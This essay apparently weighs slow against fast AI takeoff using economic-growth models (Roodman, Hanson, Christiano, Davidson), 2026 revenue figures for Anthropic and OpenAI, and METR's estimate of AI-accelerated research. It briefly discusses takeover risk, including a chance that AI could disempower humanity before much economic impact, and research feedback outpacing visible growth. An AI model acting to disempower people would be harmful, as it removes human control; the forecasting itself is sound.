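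The last point is fair, but the data after 1500 seem less decisive than Christiano suggested, because a one-off change that took several centuries and reached different countries at different times would also look gradual in world totals.

Garfinkel's hypothesis is also stronger than a slow takeoff needs. A growth rate proportional to the economy's size means B = 1, but any B above zero makes doublings shrink, and evidence against B = 1 may not rule out B = 0.55. If he is right that there was just one change, however, we can't get a value of B from history to project forward. The growth rate could stay where it is, or change again by an amount that nobody can estimate from a single earlier case. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post, takes a middle position, that past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

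### The halt since 1960

The figures for recent decades are much more reliable, and they don't show acceleration. World output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 but by only 3.4% a year between 2000 and 2025, when the economy was roughly six times larger. Taken alone, those two periods give a B of about −0.2.

Because of this, the date at which Roodman's model predicts infinite output has kept moving later. In *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo pointed out that for several decades the model had kept putting that date a few decades ahead. (TAI is transformative AI, which here means AI able to make the world economy grow ten times as fast.) He estimated that output would double between 2037 and 2040 on the model's median path. He advised against using the model to forecast AI, and suggested that anyone who did should choose a later date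 and allow for much more uncertainty.

The most common explanation for the halt in acceleration is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Tom Davidson argues in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that falling birth rates broke this loop from the late nineteenth century. Capital and technology kept growing with output, but the number of workers no longer did, and capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating.

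AI could restore the feedback loop if it did the work of people, because money can buy more computers much faster than it can produce more adults. That would be a reason to expect growth to accelerate again, even though it has not done so over the last sixty years.

Even if AI suddenly restored the old relation between the economy's size and its growth, the takeoff would probably pass Christiano's test. With B = 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the formula implies that an economy of 2019's size should have been growing at about 6.5% a year, around twice the actual rate. Output has since risen by roughly a fifth, so the implied rate is now a little over 7%. Such a return would raise growth from 3% to about 7%, and the four-year doubling would still be well in the future. AI would have to push growth far above the old trend to skip that doubling.

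### Two apparent breaks

AI Impacts checked whether output had ever doubled in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. Using figures mostly from DeLong, it found two apparent cases:

- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years. There is no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.
- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, it doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in 4,000.

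B = 2.6 would produce a fall in doubling time from 6,000 years to 1,000. The earlier fall was probably steeper. AI Impacts calculated that at the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

Both cases follow the start of farming, around 9000 BC, so they are better counted as one break than two. They also come from the part of the record that Garfinkel trusts least. AI Impacts considered the earlier case less clear because so few figures exist for that period.

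The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. The later case that came closest to qualifying was after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the 1,200 years just before. It doesn't qualify because output had already doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the rapid growth afterwards was recovery.

By Roodman's figures, output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE. If the start of farming was a break, a fast takeoff would be rare but would have one precedent, at the beginning of that period. The important question may then be whether AI will resemble farming or industry.

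### Hanson's growth modes

Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of output as three periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

Hanson joins one growth mode to the next by combining their outputs x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, the outputs add. If a is larger, the new mode mostly replaces the old one, and growth changes sharply. If a is close to 0, each mode makes the other more productive, and growth changes gradually.

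| Mode | Doubling time | Value of a for the change to this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 0.094 |

The values of *a* make sense historically. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories, which made better tools for farms. The pattern also agrees with the AI Impacts check, in which farming breaks the rule and industry does not.

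Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable parameters where a hyperbola has three, so Christiano's objection applies here too.

Recent growth is a problem for Hanson too, because a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, and the world has never come close to that. Hanson's explanation was that the change to industry was still under way and would only be half complete in 2020. His formula implies growth of about 5.7% at that point, but actual growth was 3.4%. His data include an allowance for new kinds of goods, but it averages only about 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries, too little to close the gap.

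Hanson then estimated how quickly output would double in another mode by dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speed-ups, including the one from the evolution of larger animal brains to human hunting. The results were 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He was less confident about when the next mode would arrive. If the current mode lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the previous two, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

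### When a new mode counts as fast

Hanson forecasts an abrupt change in output growth, although people usually place him among the gradualists because he argued against Yudkowsky that no single AI project was likely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Whether a new growth mode passes Christiano's test depends on how fast it grows and how sharply it takes over. If the old economy keeps growing at 3%, Hanson's formula gives the following thresholds.

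| How the new mode takes over | a | Takeoff is fast if the new mode's doubling time is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sharply, like farming | 2.4 | 10.5 months |
| By simple addition | 1 | 7 months |
| Gradually, like industry | 0.094 | 4.4 weeks |

Hanson's projected doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks are below all three thresholds, so his next mode would be a fast takeoff even if it arrived as gradually as industry did. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the industrial value of a, output grows by about 3%, 4%, 7% and 21% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The total increase is 38%, well short of doubling.

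Hanson worked through a transition of this kind, in which the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

A slower growth mode could easily meet the definition of slow takeoff. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubled every one to two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later about 10. He thought this unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition, which is consistent with the thresholds, since a doubling time of a year or more is above all of them. The shape of the transition matters most for doubling times between a few weeks and one year. With AI output doubling every three months, takeoff would be slow if AI and the old economy complemented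 each other as strongly as industry and farming did, but fast if their outputs were added together.

Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean a shorter last stage. On the gradual path with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, about 20 months pass between the end of the one-year doubling and the start of the first one-month doubling. That is close to the 23 months on the hyperbolic path with Roodman's B of 0.55, which easily passes the test. It is also more than seven times as long as on the path with B = 2, which passes too. Hanson's path instead gives people less time before the one-year doubling. Growth is above 10% in only one of the four preceding years, and the official figure for that year would appear after the doubling had begun.

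## How fast AI's output is growing, and where the economy stands in late 2026

If AI and human work are perfect substitutes, whether a takeoff passes Christiano's test depends on how fast AI's output grows. In his early 2023 model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows by a factor of less than about 3.2 a year. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by a factor of about 4.5 in the first ten months of 2026, which would produce a fast takeoff if it continued. But their growth has slowed since the summer, and their revenue is still about a thousandth of world output.

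### Adding AI output to human output

The model simply adds AI output to human output. Take human output as 1, and suppose for the moment that it doesn't grow. If AI output is x and grows by a factor of m each year, total output goes from 1 + x to 1 + mx over the next year. It doubles when 1 + mx = 2(1 + x), which gives

x = 1/(m − 2).

If AI output triples each year (m = 3), it has to equal human output for the one-year doubling to start, as in Christiano's example. If it quadruples (m = 4), it only has to be half as large as human output. If m is 2 or less, the one-year doubling never starts, because AI output at most doubles in a year and human output doesn't grow.

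Faster growth in AI output makes the test harder to pass, because AI has added less to the economy by the time the one-year doubling starts. With m = 3, AI output was 1/81 of human output four years earlier, so total output has risen from 1.01 to 2, a factor of 1.98, which narrowly fails the test. Christiano also counted ordinary growth in human output. If that growth is 3% a year, the factor is 2.19 and takeoff is slow.

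Human growth also changes the starting point slightly, to x = 0.97/(m − 2). The table includes it.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (m) | AI output when the one-year doubling starts, relative to human output | Growth of total output over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.13-fold | slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.19-fold | slow |
| 3.2 | 81% | 2.02-fold | slow, barely |
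| 4 | 49% | 1.67-fold | fast |
| 9 | 14% | 1.28-fold | fast |

Even in a slow takeoff, AI's share of the economy stays small until late. If AI output triples each year (m = 3), it reaches 1% of human output a little over four years before the one-year doubling starts, and 10% about two years before.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the post Christiano was answering, raises an objection to the output definition. It describes the AI part of the economy growing faster than the rest until it takes over. Technology could improve gradually throughout, yet AI would have no major effect on output until it was close to transforming the world. The post doesn't rule out a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test, but its author found it hard to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in output well before it becomes superintelligent.

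Christiano replied that he could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value before then. One could reach that figure by listing possible uses, or by extrapolating growth at the time for another five to ten years. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a trillion dollars is only about 1% of world output at market exchange rates, and AI could add several trillion with little visible effect on the growth figures. On the path with m = 3, output grows by only 17% in the first two of the four years but by 87% in the last two.

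The growth factor, m, is easy to get wrong in this model. One reader restated Christiano's scenario with AI's value doubling every year from $9 billion, and said AI would double a $100 trillion economy in 2033. At that rate, AI would need more than 13 years to reach $100 trillion. Even then, world output would not double within a year, because m would be only 2.

### What could make takeoff slower or faster than the model

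Christiano expected complementarity to slow takeoff down. In the simple model, total output is the sum of what people and AI would produce separately. If they make each other more productive, the total is larger than that sum, so AI starts to raise output earlier. He thought even modest complementarity would matter a lot. One form of it comes from the length of the tasks AI can handle. If an AI does an hour's work well but can't run a six-month project, people still have to run the project, and the AI makes them more productive. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this form would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

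Hanson's formula for joining growth modes gives a sense of how much this could matter. Its parameter a is 1 for simple addition and about 0.09 for the change from farming to industry. If a is 0.5, the boundary for slow takeoff rises from 3.2 to 6.6, so AI's capacity for work could grow sixfold every year and takeoff would still be slow.

One commenter under the post believed that complementarity is low enough to ignore, but would consider a slow takeoff likely if that turned out to be wrong. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual pace, the whole job goes only ten times as fast. Presumably the commenter meant that companies would then have a strong reason to remove the person, after which human work would add very little.

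Christiano accepted that full automation could have big advantages of this kind. But Amdahl's law supports his view while some steps still need a person, because that person limits how fast the whole job gets done. The disagreement is about how long it takes to automate the last few steps, which Amdahl's law doesn't determine.

He gave two reasons why AI output itself might grow more slowly. The first is that AI needs machines as well as software. Factories and computers take time to build, and doubling research labour doesn't double the research if the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. The second is that much of the growth in AI has come from investors putting in several times more money each year, which gets harder once they are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

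In the other direction, the returns to AI labour could rise. When Christiano wrote, running more copies of an AI system added very little to the economy, because the systems couldn't do much. As they improve, an extra copy should become worth at least as much as an extra worker. AI output could then grow much faster than the computing power behind it, and m would rise just as the one-year doubling approached. Takeoff would also be faster if most AI labour went into AI research, a possibility Christiano raised against his own crossover argument.

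### AI revenue in 2025 and 2026

Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the economy. In early 2023 he guessed that this revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. If revenue reached tens of trillions before the transformation, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought whether takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

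Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, takes its quarterly figures for Anthropic from the prospectus. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as in the same months a year earlier. Revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Even at the slower pace, revenue would be 4.6 times as high after a year.

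More recent figures are run rates, which take revenue over a short period, such as a day, a month or a quarter, and extend it to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By the end of October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026.

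OpenAI has grown more slowly. Its revenue run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026, roughly double the level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). At the end of November it was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

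| Run rate | End of 2025 | End of October 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $81 billion | 9 |
| OpenAI | about $20 billion | about $50 billion | 2.5 |
| Both | about $29 billion | about $131 billion | 4.5 |

The total is a better guide than either company's figure, because the two compete for the same business customers and one can grow by taking customers from the other. Growth by a factor of 4.5 in ten months is well above the boundary of 3.2 a year.

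Growth looks slower in the last few months. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion in October, by Sacra's estimate. That is 23% in about three months, or a factor of 2.3 a year. OpenAI's run rate has stopped rising. If both trends continued, takeoff would be slow. But a few months are weak evidence about a trend that has to last for years, and OpenAI's pause seems to be at least partly due to customers' disappointment with its latest model.

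If AI output was a thousandth of human output at the end of October 2026, then in the model the first one-year doubling would start in early 2029 at m = 9, in the middle of 2031 at m = 4, and in the spring of 2033 at m = 3. Only the takeoff at m = 3 would be slow.

The starting level of AI output affects the dates but not the result of the test. If AI output were really ten times as large, the one-year doubling at m = 3 would start about two years earlier, and the four years before it would look exactly the same. An error in the growth factor matters much more, because raising it from 3 to 3.5 turns a slow takeoff into a fast one.

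### Why revenue is an imperfect measure

The revenue figures are imprecise. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. The error was as large as the company's run rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic calculates its run rate by annualising 28 days of customers' usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and warns that the result is neither revenue under standard accounting rules nor a forecast. Fortune (2026) cautions that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently, so their sum is only approximate.

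The total also excludes Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, along with whatever companies gain from AI beyond what they pay for it. But it includes money that the two companies pass on to chip makers and data centres, which is part of those businesses' output. These problems mostly affect the estimated level of AI output. They distort the growth factor only if they change over time, as when customers switch developers or a company starts charging for something it used to give away.

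Falling prices are a more serious problem, because they make revenue grow more slowly than the amount of work AI does. If the price of an hour of AI work halves each year and revenue triples, the number of hours grows sixfold.

Complementarity raises the boundary for the amount of work AI does, but it lowers the boundary for revenue, because each extra hour of AI work is worth less when AI becomes plentiful and people stay scarce. In the example with a boundary of 6.6, suppose developers charge exactly what an extra hour of AI work adds to output. At that boundary, their revenue grows by a factor of only about 2.6 a year in the early stages, so complementarity lowers the revenue boundary from 3.2 to about 2.6. Someone who believes that people and AI strongly complement each other should therefore be more inclined to read the 2026 revenue figures as a sign of a fast takeoff.

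### World growth in 2026

The world economy shows no sign of takeoff. The IMF expects growth to rise only from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). At either rate, output takes more than 20 years to double.

So far, AI has affected growth mainly through spending on chips and data centres. A Chinese account of the same forecast, 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, so the world economy slowed during a year of very rapid AI growth. The IMF thinks investment in AI has raised demand and partly offset the damage from conflict in the Middle East, but says it is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity. The effect on demand varies a lot between countries. South Korea, which exports memory chips, is forecast to grow by 3.3% in 2026, and the United States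 by 2.3%, partly because it imports much of the equipment for its data centres.

The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose by about $100 billion in ten months, which is about 0.1% of world output. Even if all of that was new output, their sales would have directly added only about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth.

All sides in this debate would predict ordinary growth in 2026, so it is poor evidence for any of them. On the path with m = 3, world growth is still close to 3% in 2027 and 2028, then reaches about 6% in the year starting in spring 2029 and 10% the year after. The growth figures so far therefore give no reason to doubt a slow takeoff in the 2030s.

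### The calendar

A slow takeoff in the near future would require economic growth to speed up very soon. If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2031, the four-year doubling has to run from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, so growth has to average 19% a year. If growth in 2027 matches the IMF's forecast, it has to average 25% a year from 2028 to 2030.

| Start of the first one-year doubling | Average growth needed from January 2027 | Average growth needed from January 2028, if growth in 2027 is 3.4% |
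|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | about 80% | too late |
| January 2029 | 37% | 81% |
| January 2030 | 25% | 37% |
| January 2031 | 19% | 25% |

Each year of normal growth means that output must grow faster in later years for the takeoff to count as slow. If growth stays at 3.4% through 2029, output would have to rise by 81% in 2030 for a one-year doubling starting in January 2031 to qualify.

This timeline makes some combinations of beliefs hard to hold together, but it doesn't show when the one-year doubling will come. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, and also expects AI to double the economy within a year by 2030, should expect growth of 25% or more within about two years. If they instead expect the one-year doubling in 2040, that growth need not appear until the mid-2030s.

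### Christiano's signs from 2021

In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected people to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI on the way to powerful systems, bidding up the prices of its inputs. He also expected the valuations of AI companies to soar. Later, he expected AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars and world growth to reach 10%.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. That is more than the $50 billion at which Yudkowsky said events would start to look a little more like Christiano's world, though Yudkowsky meant spending on a single AGI project, and much of Anthropic's computing serves customers. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according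 to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

Input prices have risen too, most visibly for memory chips. The IMF says the rapidly rising cost of these chips has begun to raise the prices of goods in some rich countries. AI supply agreements and orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by nearly 30%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

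Valuations have grown faster than Christiano's later comments might suggest. In early 2023 he put the value of all investments in AGI in the low hundreds of billions of dollars. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Forlini reports that by early December Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

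The other two signs have not appeared. The two companies' combined run rate would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach $1 trillion, and world growth would have to more than triple to reach 10%. The first three signs came earlier because spending, chip prices and valuations respond to what investors expect AI to do, while revenue and output respond to what customers already use it for. Those three signs are good evidence against the possibility that powerful AI will surprise investors, which some versions of Yudkowsky's view allow. They are weaker evidence that AI will spread through the economy before much more powerful systems arrive.

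Anthropic's computing commitments suggest one way growth could slow. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. After the first twelve months, they average about $117 billion a year, only about 1.7 times the first year's amount. Revenue could hardly triple every year on computing that grows so slowly, unless each chip also became far more productive. But the commitments are a minimum, since the company can sign new contracts whenever it can pay for them.

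### What forecasters expect

The 2025 Metaculus forecasts for Christiano's clauses were 57% for four-before-one and 61% for eight-before-two. These look inconsistent at first with the forecast on WilliamKiely's (2020) question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, where 92 forecasters gave only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050.

The first question is also due to resolve in 2050, and it can resolve "yes" only if a four-year doubling has happened by then. If it resolved "no" when neither doubling had happened, its probability should be no higher than 43%. Most likely, forecasters are assuming that one of the doublings will happen and estimating the chance that the slower one comes first. But different people answered the two questions, so they may just disagree.

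On that assumption, the two forecasts can be combined. A one-year doubling would also satisfy the third question, because output would at least double over any four-year period containing it, unless output fell sharply in the rest of the period. The 43% therefore covers both kinds of takeoff. Multiplying it by 57% gives about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, which leaves 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither. The familiar figure of 57% for a slow takeoff makes forecasters look much more confident in one than they were, since they thought it more likely than not that neither kind would happen by 2050.

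These forecasts also predate 2026. In October 2025, forecasters' median date for transformative AI was May 2042. Most of the growth in AI revenue has happened since, and Christiano now thinks superintelligence could come much sooner than he once thought. An earlier date makes a quick doubling of output before 2050 more likely, so 43% is probably too low now. It also leaves weaker systems less time to double output first, so 57% is probably too high.

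## Whether automated AI research outruns the economy

Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about a thousandth of world output, which is too little to affect global growth. AI research is also a tiny part of the world economy, so AI could transform the field while adding almost nothing to output. If faster research then led to superintelligence within a year or two, the most dangerous stage of takeoff could pass before the growth figures looked unusual.

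### Millions of workers instead of billions

As Christiano pointed out, developers could put half of all AI labour into AI research, and progress would start to accelerate that much earlier.

Suppose a million people work on AI research, which is a generous count. If developers put 1% of AI labour into research, AI must do the work of 100 million people in total before its research labour matches theirs, compared with two million if developers put in half. If AI labour triples every year, putting half into research instead of 1% brings that moment forward by about three and a half years.

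The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so the labour of two million more would raise output by less than a tenth of a percent. If AI labour kept tripling every year, it would take almost seven more years to match the whole workforce, which leaves plenty of time for a four-year doubling of output. But its growth would probably speed up once AI had doubled the research effort behind it. In Christiano's simple model, takeoff is fast if AI labour grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year, so even a slight acceleration would be enough.

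### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* was the first detailed model of this process. Davidson distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its effects on the world grow, and mostly measures the first. His main measure is the number of years between AI that could "readily" automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

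Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job, such as a plumber working out where a leak is. Each task counts in proportion to what people earn by doing it. "Readily" means companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. The definition doesn't require them to do so, so this kind of takeoff could run from start to finish while output hardly changed.

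The model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them.

As AI becomes more valuable, investors spend more on chips, training and research, so effective compute rises. AI can then do more tasks, including some of the work of designing algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute rise faster. In Davidson's simulations, this automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

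Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 on a conservative guess, or 1.8 on a more aggressive one, by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Effective compute would then probably grow more than fivefold a year, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold. Davidson's median was three years, which requires growth of about 22-fold a year.

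The size of the gap is largely a guess. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing. If even a well-trained chimpanzee could not do 20% of human work, the gap might be only tenfold, and at 22-fold growth a year it would close in nine months. But the gap could be larger if AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson pointed out that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, which were mostly in farming, using methods that bring them no closer to doing the rest.

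Davidson's probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. Davidson warned that they were not robust.

| Length of takeoff | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | From 20% to 100% of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before it could automate the rest of the economy, so the count in the last column starts earlier and takeoff looks slower. Both columns describe the same events, but someone watching AI research would notice them sooner, and have more time to respond, than someone watching the economy.

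### Davidson's guess about output

Davidson also described takeoff by how much less time each doubling of output takes than the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half as long.

Starting from today's doubling time of 23 years, this gives successive doublings of about 5.8 years, 1.9 years and one year. Output would double in less than four years before it first doubled in one year, so Davidson's central path meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. The one-year doubling would start nearly eight years after the 5.8-year doubling began. But Davidson gave more than a 20% chance to a doubling that takes less than an eighth as long as the one before. If a doubling of about eight months followed the 5.8-year one, takeoff would be fast.

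These figures leave out delays in adoption. Davidson guessed that companies would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, if the AI was aligned. Yet the median time from AI *able* to do 20% of tasks to AI able to do all of them was only three years, and superintelligence would probably follow within another year. Together, the central guesses describe a takeoff that is slow by the output definition, with superintelligence arriving partway through.

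Davidson also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. That is about 3% of world output at market exchange rates. Spread over a few years, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary good growth.

### Later models

Newer models track progress inside AI companies instead of the share of tasks across the economy that AI could do. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, follows AI from full automation of coding to superintelligence. It puts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant part of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

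The original version judged how close AI was to automating coding by the length of the programming tasks it could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered this method weak because nobody knows how long the tasks must be before a company can do without human programmers. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by estimating how often the extra speed doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which makes engineers five times as fast.

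Davidson has since built a simpler model, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback.

### Chips, experiments and factories

That condition is the main point of dispute. Sceptics argue that AI research also needs things that AI labour can't supply, above all chips for experiments. Laboratories already keep their chips busy day and night, so extra engineers can't run more experiments on them, and AI engineers also need chips to run on. They add that if ordinary engineering work were the bottleneck, laboratories could already have solved it by hiring more engineers.

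Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did all their other work instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

AI could get around this limit by helping to make more chips, but that requires factories, power stations and mines. Building them takes years and adds to output straight away. If the feedback depends on them, world growth should pick up before AI does all the research by itself.

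The usual reply is that AI could get more out of the chips laboratories already have. A researcher with better judgement runs fewer useless experiments, and a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for every later experiment. How far this can go is uncertain, since the easiest improvements may run out first.

Physical limits also affect output directly, and Davidson's model includes them. With buildings, machines and technology held fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. That still allows two doublings, so the limit does not rule out a fast takeoff. If the rise happened evenly over two to eight years, a four-year doubling would come first and takeoff would be slow. If it took less than two years, takeoff would be fast. If it took much more than eight, output would need another source of growth to double within four years.

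### What OpenAI and METR measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence on how much research AI can do. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in, with tasks grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may have come from researchers choosing tasks better.

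The agents still perform very unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Research projects consist of many tasks, and one failure can delay the rest. If its successes were independent, an agent that completes each task 46% of the time would complete five in a row only 2% of the time. People therefore still have to direct the work and fix it when it goes wrong.

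OpenAI's researchers still rely heavily on these agents. On an average day in October, each researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a laboratory probably wouldn't use so much computing on agents if extra engineering work had little value. This weakens the sceptics' argument about hiring, but it doesn't show how much the agents speed up research.

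A survey of 101 people gives a rough estimate of how much agents raise productivity. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They said the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

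METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

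Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer research problems may be slower.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

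Making research 1.7 times as fast requires more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing. If the pace of research were proportional to the square root of labour and the square root of computing, researchers would have to be about 2.9 times as productive to achieve that speedup.

The figure of 1.7 is close to Davidson's aggressive guess of 1.8 for when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. He thought such AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to output, but Anthropic and OpenAI earn little more than 1% of that. Either companies are adopting AI much more slowly than they profitably could, or AI research is further ahead of the economy than Davidson expected. Both explanations make it more likely that the feedback will run its course before output responds.

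### The forecasts for 2027

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than have the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

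Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had made the most aggressive of their forecasts, a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Under that version of their model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They based the new forecast on several methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
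| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research work Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up from each extra benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simpler model | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | median of February 2027 |

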